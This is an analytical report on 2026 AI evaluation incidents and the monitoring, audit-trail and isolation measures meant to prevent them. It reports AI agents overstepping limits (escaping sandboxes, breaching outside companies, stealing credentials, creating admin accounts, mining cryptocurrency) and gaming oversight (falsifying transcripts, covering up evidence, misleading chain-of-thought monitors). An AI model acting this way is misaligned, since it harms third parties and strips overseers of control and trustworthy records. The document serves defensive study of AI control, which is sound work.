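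How much outside access a test needs depends on its purpose, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Writing an exploit for a known program requires the program, some tools and perhaps documentation, while planning a campaign from first search to stolen data requires much more access to the outside world. Irregular's argument applies to the second kind of test, but even there it doesn't justify the connections behind the summer's incidents. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company admitted it provided the access unintentionally. The models were also told in their prompts that there was no connection, so these runs weren't a fair test of how a model behaves when it knows it is online.

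Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not. This is accurate, but it is at least as good a reason for better control as for wider access.

Anthropic allows exceptions to its default. Before a pre-release model gets internet access, the company and the evaluator will determine together whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its declared scope. In the British AI Security Institute's test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions over a deliberately open connection, which shows how demanding this condition is. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), from the electronic-evidence organisation EDRM, rightly distinguishes such behaviour from a sandbox escape. Because the agents were allowed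 to use the connection, the institute would have needed to limit what they could send over it.

Supervised access could be acceptable if it met all of these conditions. The test should address a question that can't be answered in a closed environment, and the agent should first complete as much of it as possible offline. Every target should belong to the tester or to someone who has consented. Testers should create any outside accounts in advance and keep the credentials in a broker. The network should block new destinations and requests that submit data until a person approves them. In Podala Narasimha's design, each approval applies to one exact call and then expires, so an agent can't use it for anything else.

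Human approval limits the size of such a test. If 1,000 runs each produce ten requests that need a decision, and each decision takes one minute, reviewers need about 167 hours. They would also get tired and start approving requests without reading them properly, a risk that Podala Narasimha acknowledges. Approving more requests automatically would save time but give the agents more access. Reviewers can't realistically check requests this way in an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, like OpenAI's in July, so live access is practical only for a small number of closely watched runs.

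## Why were the breaches noticed late, and what stops a run in time?

Testers who can't approve every request need monitoring that picks out the few runs requiring a decision. OpenAI had some monitoring in the summer of 2026, and it produced usable warnings. Its staff saw agents on the internet about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had less such monitoring and learned of its cases only after the runs had ended, in one case about seven months later.

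### How long each discovery took

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's July disclosure and September assessment. The last row shows the British AI Security Institute's test for comparison. Times are in UTC.

| Case | First outside access | First signal | Decision taken | Run stopped | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | 26 May, 18:24 | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Runs continued | No | No notice reported |
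| OpenAI, June | As above | 27 June, alert about a port sweep | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | No | No notice reported |
| OpenAI, early July | As above | 5 July, alert after the package proxy failed | Rebuild the proxy | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July | JFrog on 6 July |
| OpenAI, after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03, alert about unusual use of Artifactory identities | Stop ExploitGym | From 17:37 on 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
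| Anthropic, first three cases | April at the earliest | 23 July, review of old transcripts | Stop all cybersecurity evaluations | Runs already over | 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August, while gathering transcripts for METR | Search far more transcripts | Run already over | After the discovery, the public on 9 September |
| AI Security Institute | Intended, with harmful activity from 25 July | 28 July, alert about Tor traffic | Stop every run | Within an hour | The public on 4 August |

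OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, as OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on 21 July. But the alert came about six days after the last recorded actions at Hugging Face, and it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped its intruder. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. The two companies linked the incidents on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

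Even after the successful alert of 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin ending the runs. In that time, agents read the 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine.

Anthropic had no comparable alert to act on. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but Anthropic says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers had checked a random tenth of the 141,006 runs in its first search, the chance of including at least one of the six break-ins would have been:

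1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

Four of those six runs attacked the same company, so even a lucky sample would probably have revealed only one of the three incidents.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed", because staff did notice the activity. In June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to move through the network, but they let the run continue.

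OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but the setting suggests one. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan ports and exploit flaws, so once responders had linked the sweep to such a test, they had a harmless explanation for it. That explanation was incomplete because the test permitted attacks only on its target, not on Artifactory. Monitors and responders need the list of permitted targets to make this distinction, which may be why Anthropic now asks evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

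Responsibility was also divided. Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by the end of June, but the leaders handling the July outage overlooked it. Similarly, either Anthropic or Irregular could have watched the network traffic, but neither did so effectively.

OpenAI also seems to have lacked a quick way to stop one type of run everywhere. It is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. Without one, the July shutdown took days. Responders blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July and reported all workloads using the family of research models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A faster way to stop the run would have made no difference in June, because responders didn't want to stop it then.

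### Firewall alerts in the training of ROME

A similar misreading had already occurred at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model for programming and other multi-step work. The team met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

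The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although they were not part of any task.

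In one case, an agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. In a reverse tunnel, the controlled machine makes the first connection, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training.

According to the paper, the first signal came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, which track how well a model is learning. Researchers who looked only at performance could have missed the behaviour. The firewall detected it because it monitored traffic from outside the agent's environment and didn't rely on what the agent reported about itself. But the alert identified only the servers, so the team had to match it with other records to find out who was responsible. OpenAI's responders made that connection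 in June, so ROME's team succeeded mainly by treating agent activity as a security problem after identifying it.

### Blocking, paging and stopping

Anthropic's new classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then investigates. Anthropic built a modified version for training, where giving a model less reward whenever a monitor catches it can teach the model to avoid being caught.

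OpenAI's system relies more on people. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that stops an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

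The rule reverses the burden of proof, which could have helped on 19 July. If responders had used the full 30 minutes after the alert, they would have paused the runs at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule would have been less useful on 27 June, when responders had no doubt that the activity was real and could easily have taken "false positive" to mean "only a test". The rule needs to define what counts as a dangerous action, including during a hacking exercise.

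OpenAI is writing such a definition. It plans to escalate events such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and to specify who may pause a run, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes a related definition that three US agencies published in October as part of voluntary guidance. That definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. Under it, the June activity would probably have counted as an incident before any outsider was harmed.

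Two consecutive 30-minute periods still give agents a long time to act. In June, they created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of obtaining their token, and in July they shared Hugging Face's production credentials 26 minutes after the first leak. For actions like these, a control that blocks the action before anyone investigates is much safer than one that only pages someone.

### Would OpenAI have had a day's warning?

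The monitors that read models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI says the August version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a later replay of the recorded activity, the expanded system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

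According to OpenAI's event table, after the rebuild agents first reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and Hugging Face's first file leaked at 04:38 on 11 July. Paging staff 30 minutes after agents reached the internet would have alerted them about 76 hours before the leak, so the claim of more than a day is plausible and even modest.

But "escaped their sandbox" could also refer to the break-out of 9 July, when an agent took control of its virtual machine and then got round the network controls. A lead of just over 30 hours would put the alert at about 22:30 that day, when agents had already been running code in the Modal customer's application for 14 hours. The replay supports an early warning for Hugging Face, but on this reading it would have come too late for the Modal customer, the first outside victim. If the alert had followed the internet access on 8 July, it would have come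 almost 32 hours before the Modal break-in.

A replay is also easier than live detection. OpenAI says in its summary of the incident that it used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitor's ability to find these behaviours, so the replay is a weak test of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's claims about its response, which were outside their assignment. The replay can't show how people would have responded to the alert. Pausing only the run that loaded the first web page would have left thousands of other agents working with the same proxy.

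An episode in September is better evidence because the monitoring was live. According to Business Today, a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. This is a great improvement on July, but one case doesn't show how many others the system missed.

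### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Monitoring at this scale has a problem that better detectors only partly solve. Suppose an evaluation has 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If a responder spends 30 minutes on each alarm, the evaluation needs about 505 hours of review. A responder who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training programme, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

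The 1% also has to apply to a whole run. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per task. If a detector checks every call separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run sets off at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.99^289 ≈ 0.95

Almost every run would produce an alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the detector could err on only about one call in 29,000.

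Staged checks reduce the burden. A fast first check examines everything, and a slower one examines only what the first flagged. The table assumes that the second check keeps 99% of the real alarms.

| Arrangement | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 505 hours |
| Second check passes 1% of the false alarms | 9.8 | 10 | 10 hours |
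| Second check passes 20% of the false alarms | 9.8 | 200 | 105 hours |

In the second row, half of the remaining alarms are real, and the extra check adds almost no missed attacks. The third row shows what can happen when the same things mislead both checks. Later checks can't recover a dangerous run that the first check missed, so the first check should flag too much rather than too little.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages: probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, a second model reviews the reasoning and tool use, an investigative agent can read the whole transcript, an automated investigation follows, and then people respond. Anthropic's widened search for past incidents first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained.

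The usefulness of alarms depends as much on the share of dangerous runs as on the detector. The same detector, which catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, would have produced about 1,410 false alarms across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, six of which were break-ins. Only one alarm in 238 would have been real. At OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the message board. If OpenAI launched 30,000, the detector would have produced about 1,190 real alarms and 290 false ones. False alarms are a serious obstacle to finding one reckless agent, but they wouldn't have hidden a group this large.

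False alarms also do less harm when the response is automatic. Stopping 1,000 harmless runs loses 1% of the evaluation, which testers can usually accept, whereas paging staff 1,000 times would overwhelm a small team. The main drawback is that a detector is more likely to stop inventive agents, so the remaining runs could understate what a model can do. Testers can check for this by repeating the stopped runs under close supervision.

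### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through several monitors, including an offline monitor that reviews transcripts later and the classifier behind auto mode, a feature of its coding product that denies risky actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 and PyPI | Opus 4.7 and the namesake company | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
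| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Probably missed |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the model's actions as allowed. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input made it far better at catching Mythos 5, but would probably have made it miss the internal research model. Since neither version is good enough alone, evaluators could run both and act if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

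Anthropic had told the auto-mode classifier not to block the intended activities of capture-the-flag tasks, and suspects that the 7% result arose because the internal model's attack looked too much like one. OpenAI's responders may have made the same mistake in June. The classifiers that protect Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, but apparently because the instructions described an attack, so they would also stop legitimate hacking tests. The new live monitors performed best, though Anthropic built them after the incidents and gives no false-alarm rate.

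A model's written reasoning may also become less useful as a warning sign. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra could alter its written reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of test cases of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only used tools. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring to soon lose most of its value where it matters, but acknowledges that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular escape attempts.

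OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability. Even so, a developer that monitors its models by reading their written reasoning should expect this to become less effective with each generation.

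Network alarms avoid this problem, and a closed network makes them much more precise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now believes it should train its leading models without live internet access. If no run has a legitimate reason to contact the outside, any successful connection can trigger an alarm that needs little interpretation. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception, which could include a fake password that no task requires, so that any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. These alarms go off later than a monitor that checks commands before they run, because the agent has to act first. They also have to report to a system that the agent can't alter, even if it has read the sensors' credentials, as OpenAI's agents had.

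## What should an audit trail record, and who may change it?

An audit trail is a lasting record of who or what took each action, when, and with what permission. Responders need one as soon as an alarm goes off, because the alarm rarely shows what happened before it. Nobody, including the people who run the test, should be able to change an entry once a system has written it. Investigators in the summer of 2026 had plenty of records, but found it harder to match records from different systems and work out what was missing.

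For any suspicious action, an investigator needs to know which run took it, which identity the run used, what the target was, who authorized the action and what the result was. No single system can record all of this.

| Question | Fields to record | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which run acted? | Run number, task, model version, number of the action within the run, time | Harness, model transcript |
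| Under which identity? | Account or token, who launched the run, when the token expires | Identity system |
| On what? | Command, file or service, destination address | Host, network, the service itself |
| By whose permission? | Targets the task allowed, rule that let the action through, person who approved an exception | Harness, network, identity system |
| With what result? | Success or failure, amount of data sent, changes to machines, accounts and network rules | Host, network, cloud control plane |

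The cloud control plane is the service customers use to create machines and change network rules. The control plane's records should include changes like the one OpenAI's agents made on 19 July, when they gave load balancers public addresses.

An audit trail should record what the task permitted the agent to do, which is the easiest field to leave out. In his survey of agent harnesses, Wei counts records as structured if they include details such as times, user identities and operations. Those details alone wouldn't show whether the task allowed an operation, which OpenAI's responders seem to have misjudged in June. The harness should copy these permissions into the record when the run starts, because someone may edit the task later.

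### One request through every source

In this invented example, an agent in run 4821 asks a package proxy for a public web page instead of a package. The table shows what each source would contribute.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:39:50 | Cloud control plane | Creates virtual machine 77 for run 4821 |
| 13:40:02 | Identity system | Issues run 4821 a token for the package proxy, valid until 15:40 |
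| 14:02:07 | Model transcript | Action 212: the model reasons that a bug report may help, then writes a download command |
| 14:02:07 | Harness | Passes on action 212 of run 4821, whose only permitted target is machine 78 |
| 14:02:08 | Host | A download program starts on machine 77 |
| 14:02:08 | Network | Machine 77 connects to the package proxy, and rule 12 allows it |
| 14:02:09 | Package proxy | Accepts run 4821's token, contacts the public website and returns 48 kilobytes |

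Only the proxy's entry proves that the request reached the internet. The network monitor records it as a permitted connection to an internal service, like thousands of others. The control plane's entry matters because the host and network records identify only a machine, and a cloud provider may give the same address to another customer's machine an hour later.

The transcript is the only source that contains the model's reasoning, but it can't replace the other sources. A model may write one command that starts a script, which may then make thousands of requests that never appear in the transcript.

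Podala Narasimha recommends linking each request, model call, tool call, cluster action and approval in a single trace. Every entry in the trace therefore needs the same identifier, such as the run number. The agent's program shouldn't supply this identifier, because an agent could omit it or copy another run's number. A component outside the sandbox can add the identifier after checking the request's token and the machine that sent the request.

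Entries also need accurate times. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover those within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. A harness could have recorded the time of each action by adding a few bytes to its entry.

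### What a shared credential hides

If 3,000 active runs share one credential, a request made with it could have come from any of them. The credential that OpenAI's workloads shared for Artifactory created this problem. Investigators can sometimes narrow down the runs by machine address or timing, but otherwise they have to search transcripts for the command. A shared credential also makes the response more disruptive, because revoking it interrupts every run that depends on it.

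Removing the credential doesn't make requests traceable again if the service then accepts them without a login. OpenAI's rebuilt server accepted requests without a login in July, so a login record could not have identified the runs that sent them.

Giving each run its own identity solves most of this. When a run starts, the identity system issues a token that names the run and the person who launched it. The token works for one service and expires soon after the run should end. If a request under that token looks wrong, responders can identify the run in one step and revoke its access without affecting the other 2,999 runs.

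Podala Narasimha's design contains most of these parts. Each agent has its own identity and short-lived tokens, which can name both the agent and the user it works for. The service that receives a token then allows only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. For cloud services, the design replaces permanent keys with temporary credentials tied to the agent's identity, so the provider's own log also shows which agent acted. He writes about agents that manage computer clusters, so a test with thousands of copies of one agent needs a separate identity for each run.

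Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft and also help investigators, because a token that appears after its run has ended shows that something has gone wrong. But an intruder with the signing key can forge a new token and put any name in it, as agents with OpenAI's stolen key could have done on 19 July. If the identity system keeps a list of every token it issues, investigators can detect a forged token because it has no matching entry.

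The audit trail should also record new accounts. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. If each account's record names the run that created it, an investigator can trace a chain of accounts back to the original run. If thousands of runs share a credential, the investigator can trace the chain only to that credential, not to a particular run.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

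A hash function turns data of any length into a short value. With a good function, even a tiny change to the data produces a different value, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each event also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is event number i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. As a toy example, let each event be a number, start with h(0) = 0, and let H be the remainder when 7 × h(i−1) + e(i) is divided by 101. Suppose an intruder changes event 3 from 33 to 34.

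| Event | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 45 | 28 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 | 34 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 96 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 74 |

Events 4 and 5 are unchanged, but their hashes differ because each hash depends on all earlier events. The intruder can easily defeat this toy function by also changing event 4 from 8 to 1, which returns that event's hash to 96 and the last hash to 25. With a real function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values, finding such a substitute is practically impossible.

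An intruder who controls the log has a simpler option, which is to change event 3 and recalculate all the later hashes. The resulting chain is consistent and ends in 74, so an investigator who has only that log can't detect the change. Deleting events 4 and 5 also works, because the first three events still form a valid chain, ending in 27. Anyone who knows from another source that the fifth hash was 25 can easily detect both changes.

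The system therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to a place that its own administrators can't alter. If it sends one every minute, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the events recorded since the last hash. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a year of hashes takes about 17 megabytes. Sending the events themselves is better, because a hash can show that someone changed an entry but can't restore the original.

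OpenAI copied the contents of its message board on 20 July, a day after agents became administrators of the cluster where Artifactory ran. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board elsewhere on 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, it could have checked whether anyone had changed those messages since.

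A chain protects an entry only once it is written, so it also preserves entries that were false from the start. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own transcripts. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR's investigators estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The program that writes the trail should therefore run outside the sandbox and record only what it observes directly.

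Few agent harnesses offer this kind of protection. In Wei's survey of 70 projects, 40% had no audit at all, 35% kept simple text logs, 20% kept structured records and 5% had a trail designed to reveal tampering. The survey covers mostly open-source projects, and an operator can add logging at the host or in the network, so real test environments may have better records. But an operator who relies on the harness alone will usually have too few records to answer the five questions.

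### Who may write, read and delete

The agent should have no access to the audit trail. Even reading it could give the agent credentials from other runs or show it what the monitors detect. The harness, host sensors and network devices should only be able to add entries to it. If someone finds an error, they should add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

Administrators of the test environment need to search the audit trail but shouldn't be able to delete from it, because an agent may gain any right they hold. In July, agents obtained administrator rights over both the package server and the cluster around it. Only a different group, with separate accounts, should be able to delete entries, and each deletion should be recorded in the trail.

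When an outside evaluator runs the environment and a developer runs the model, each may hold only part of the audit trail. They need to agree in advance who records the network traffic and how both get a copy, or they could repeat the gap between Anthropic and Irregular.

Outside investigators depend on the company they are investigating. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but couldn't collect it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't. The investigators could have checked this themselves if a third party had held hashes since before the incident. They would also have needed a numbered list of all runs, because a hash chain can't reveal a run that nobody recorded.

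### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion combines the agents' logs from the Modal container with the company's own logs. According to the summary that Schneier reprinted, the company matched the agents' logs to shell commands and benchmark submissions, then compared these with records from its public interface and dataset workers. The earliest action it recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the first file leaked from Hugging Face.

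Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have covered those two days, because the agents were working on other companies' systems. The company was lucky that the logs in the container survived, since nobody was protecting the container as evidence. If the agents had deleted those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about how the attack began.

Hugging Face used language models for most of the log reading. According to its first disclosure, AI agents went through more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the logged credentials in-house.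 Hugging Face sensibly advises having such a model ready before an incident.

Faster analysis is less accurate, though. The same disclosure contained the mistake about the dataset loader's flaws that Hugging Face later corrected. Wijk and colleagues, who also relied heavily on AI agents, report that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Each finding from an AI agent's analysis should cite the original entries so that a person can check it.

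Matching credentials linked Hugging Face's investigation to OpenAI's on 20 July. A credential is a long random string, so a match is almost never a coincidence. Similar methods and timing are weaker evidence because many attackers share them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents had stored material.

If the companies had compared server names and accounts when they were in contact on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, so this may not have been possible.

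### Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic had no specific complaint to investigate when it searched its first 141,006 runs. To save time, it relied on AI agents, which missed the set of transcripts that included the January break-in. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read, so reading the chosen ones more carefully could not have corrected it.

The later search of 481 million transcripts avoided most of that choice. It even included the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts for part of a task. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52. The search found the four known incidents again.

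Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but it is weaker than it sounds. If a search catches only half of all incidents, and catches or misses each one independently, the chance that it finds all four is:

0.5^4 = 1/16

A search that poor would therefore pass the check about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than a new kind of incident. A stronger check would be to plant a few dozen artificial incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

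The first stage also detected internet access only indirectly. A public address appears in a transcript only if the model writes it or a tool prints it, and it may appear even if the run never went online. Complete network records, with a run number on each connection, would identify every run that contacted an outside address. Reviewers could then focus on what those runs did.

Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble choosing transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285 that showed signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196 that mentioned the message board's location. The larger set led them to revise their report considerably. To estimate what was still missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If that figure comes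 from the 100 messages alone, it could be off by about six percentage points. Some of the gaps arose when containers reset, which is another reason to store records outside the containers.

### Cost, retention and private data

The basic records take up little space. Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per run in ExploitGym. If each call leads to six one-kilobyte entries, a run produces about 1.7 megabytes and 141,006 runs produce about 245 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Transcripts of 5 million tokens each, at four bytes per token, would need about 2.8 terabytes for the same number of runs, which is still modest for an AI developer. Full copies of network traffic could take far more space, so testers might keep connection details for every run but store the contents only of requests that go through a proxy.

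Reading the records is much more expensive than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 of model access in six days to study about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $310 per transcript. At that rate, studying 141,006 runs would cost about $43 million, and studying the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic escalated would cost about $2.8 billion. Large searches therefore have to be much shallower than a close investigation, and developers save more by making records easy to search than by storing fewer of them.

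A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping transcripts and the records that link them, and any investigation should suspend deletion. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later, so deleting records after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. Agents wrote their first file to OpenAI's package server on 20 April, and a 90-day limit for that record would have expired on the day of the July alert. These delays probably understate the problem, because nobody can find an old incident after deleting its records.

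Keeping everything for a year also creates risks. A log of an agent's commands will contain passwords the agent found, and the transcript of a break-in may contain a second copy of the data the model took from its victims, such as the email addresses that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded. Publishing these records adds to the risk. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, while Hugging Face removed or generalised live credentials and host names in its public replay of the July attack.

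Testers can reduce the danger by keeping sensitive contents in a separate store that fewer people can read. The main trail then holds only a hash of each item combined with a random number, so that nobody can guess a short item, such as an email address, by trying likely values. If the testers later delete the item and its random number, the hash stays in place and the chain remains valid.

Credentials need slightly different treatment, because investigators want to recognise the same one in several places. Long random tokens are practically impossible to guess, so a plain hash is enough to protect them, and the same token always produces the same hash. Two companies can compare lists of hashes to see whether they are investigating the same theft, without sending each other a working credential.

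## How can anyone check that the isolation holds?

An audit trail reveals a failed boundary only after an agent has crossed it. Testers can find the failure earlier only by trying to cross the boundary themselves, before the first run and again whenever something changes. Anthropic, which missed the open connections in Irregular's environments, now requires such checks from outside evaluators, and OpenAI plans to have its own models test its research environments regularly.

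### Before the first run

The simplest check is to try every outbound route the test should block. Testers start a sandbox exactly as the harness would, then try to look up external domain names, load a web page and contact internal services that the task doesn't need. The best destination is a server they own, because the sandbox may display an error even when a request got through, and the server's log shows whether it arrived.

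Testers need to repeat these attempts from every machine the agent might control and with any credentials planted in the exercise. Three of the four routes in Anthropic's cases led through such credentials or through the target machines. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to take over its targets, and once it does, it can use their network connections.

The next check is whether the task can be solved, which Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm in principle before a run. The best evidence is a reference solution, a script that captures the flag by the intended route in the same environment. Testers who also run it at intervals during the evaluation will notice if a target goes offline, like the one Irregular's environment shut down after 24 hours.

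ExploitGym can't fully meet this requirement because some of its tasks have no known solution. An evaluator could drop those tasks, but some may be solvable and would be the best measure of a very strong model. A reasonable alternative is to run them separately, with fewer agents and closer supervision.

Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will go out of scope. A test like this should use a simulated outside world, because it invites the behaviour that the other checks are meant to prevent.

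A configuration review compares what the designers intended with what the accounts, machines and network rules permit. At OpenAI, such a review could have found the shared upload credential and the service accounts with excessive rights. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but the company was still fixing them at the end of August.

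### Asking the model to escape

Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access. Ideally, it sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation starts, since the evaluation may run thousands of times.

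The second sandbox contains the model if it breaks out of the first. It needs its own check, since even SandboxEscapeBench had a default login on the virtual machine around its containers. It should also have a different design, because otherwise the same flaw may let the model out of both.

Having a model try to escape the inner sandbox is informative only if the test includes the services that agents will be able to contact. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package proxy, so a model probing a bare virtual machine would have missed the most important route. Testers can put a copy of the proxy inside the outer sandbox and connect it to a server that stands in for the internet.

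Developers also can't rely on the model to report what it finds. In October, METR warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised developers to treat the tools that record the systems' actions as critical to security. The outer sandbox's records are better evidence of an escape than the model's account.

Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for all its simulations on an unreleased model, and a long escape test would use up much of that time. Irregular could do most of the probing in advance with the strongest model already available, but this would miss flaws that only the new model can find. The developer has the new model for longer and could run the test itself if Irregular gave it a copy of the environment.

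### What penetration tests found

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt and colleagues ran penetration tests on a commercial coding assistant and a platform for building agents in 2025 and published the results in 2026.

The testers ran their own code inside both products and found that both allowed outbound connections. From the coding assistant's container, they connected to a server they controlled. The hosting environment's logging and monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. A test that checked only whether monitoring was switched on would have missed this problem.

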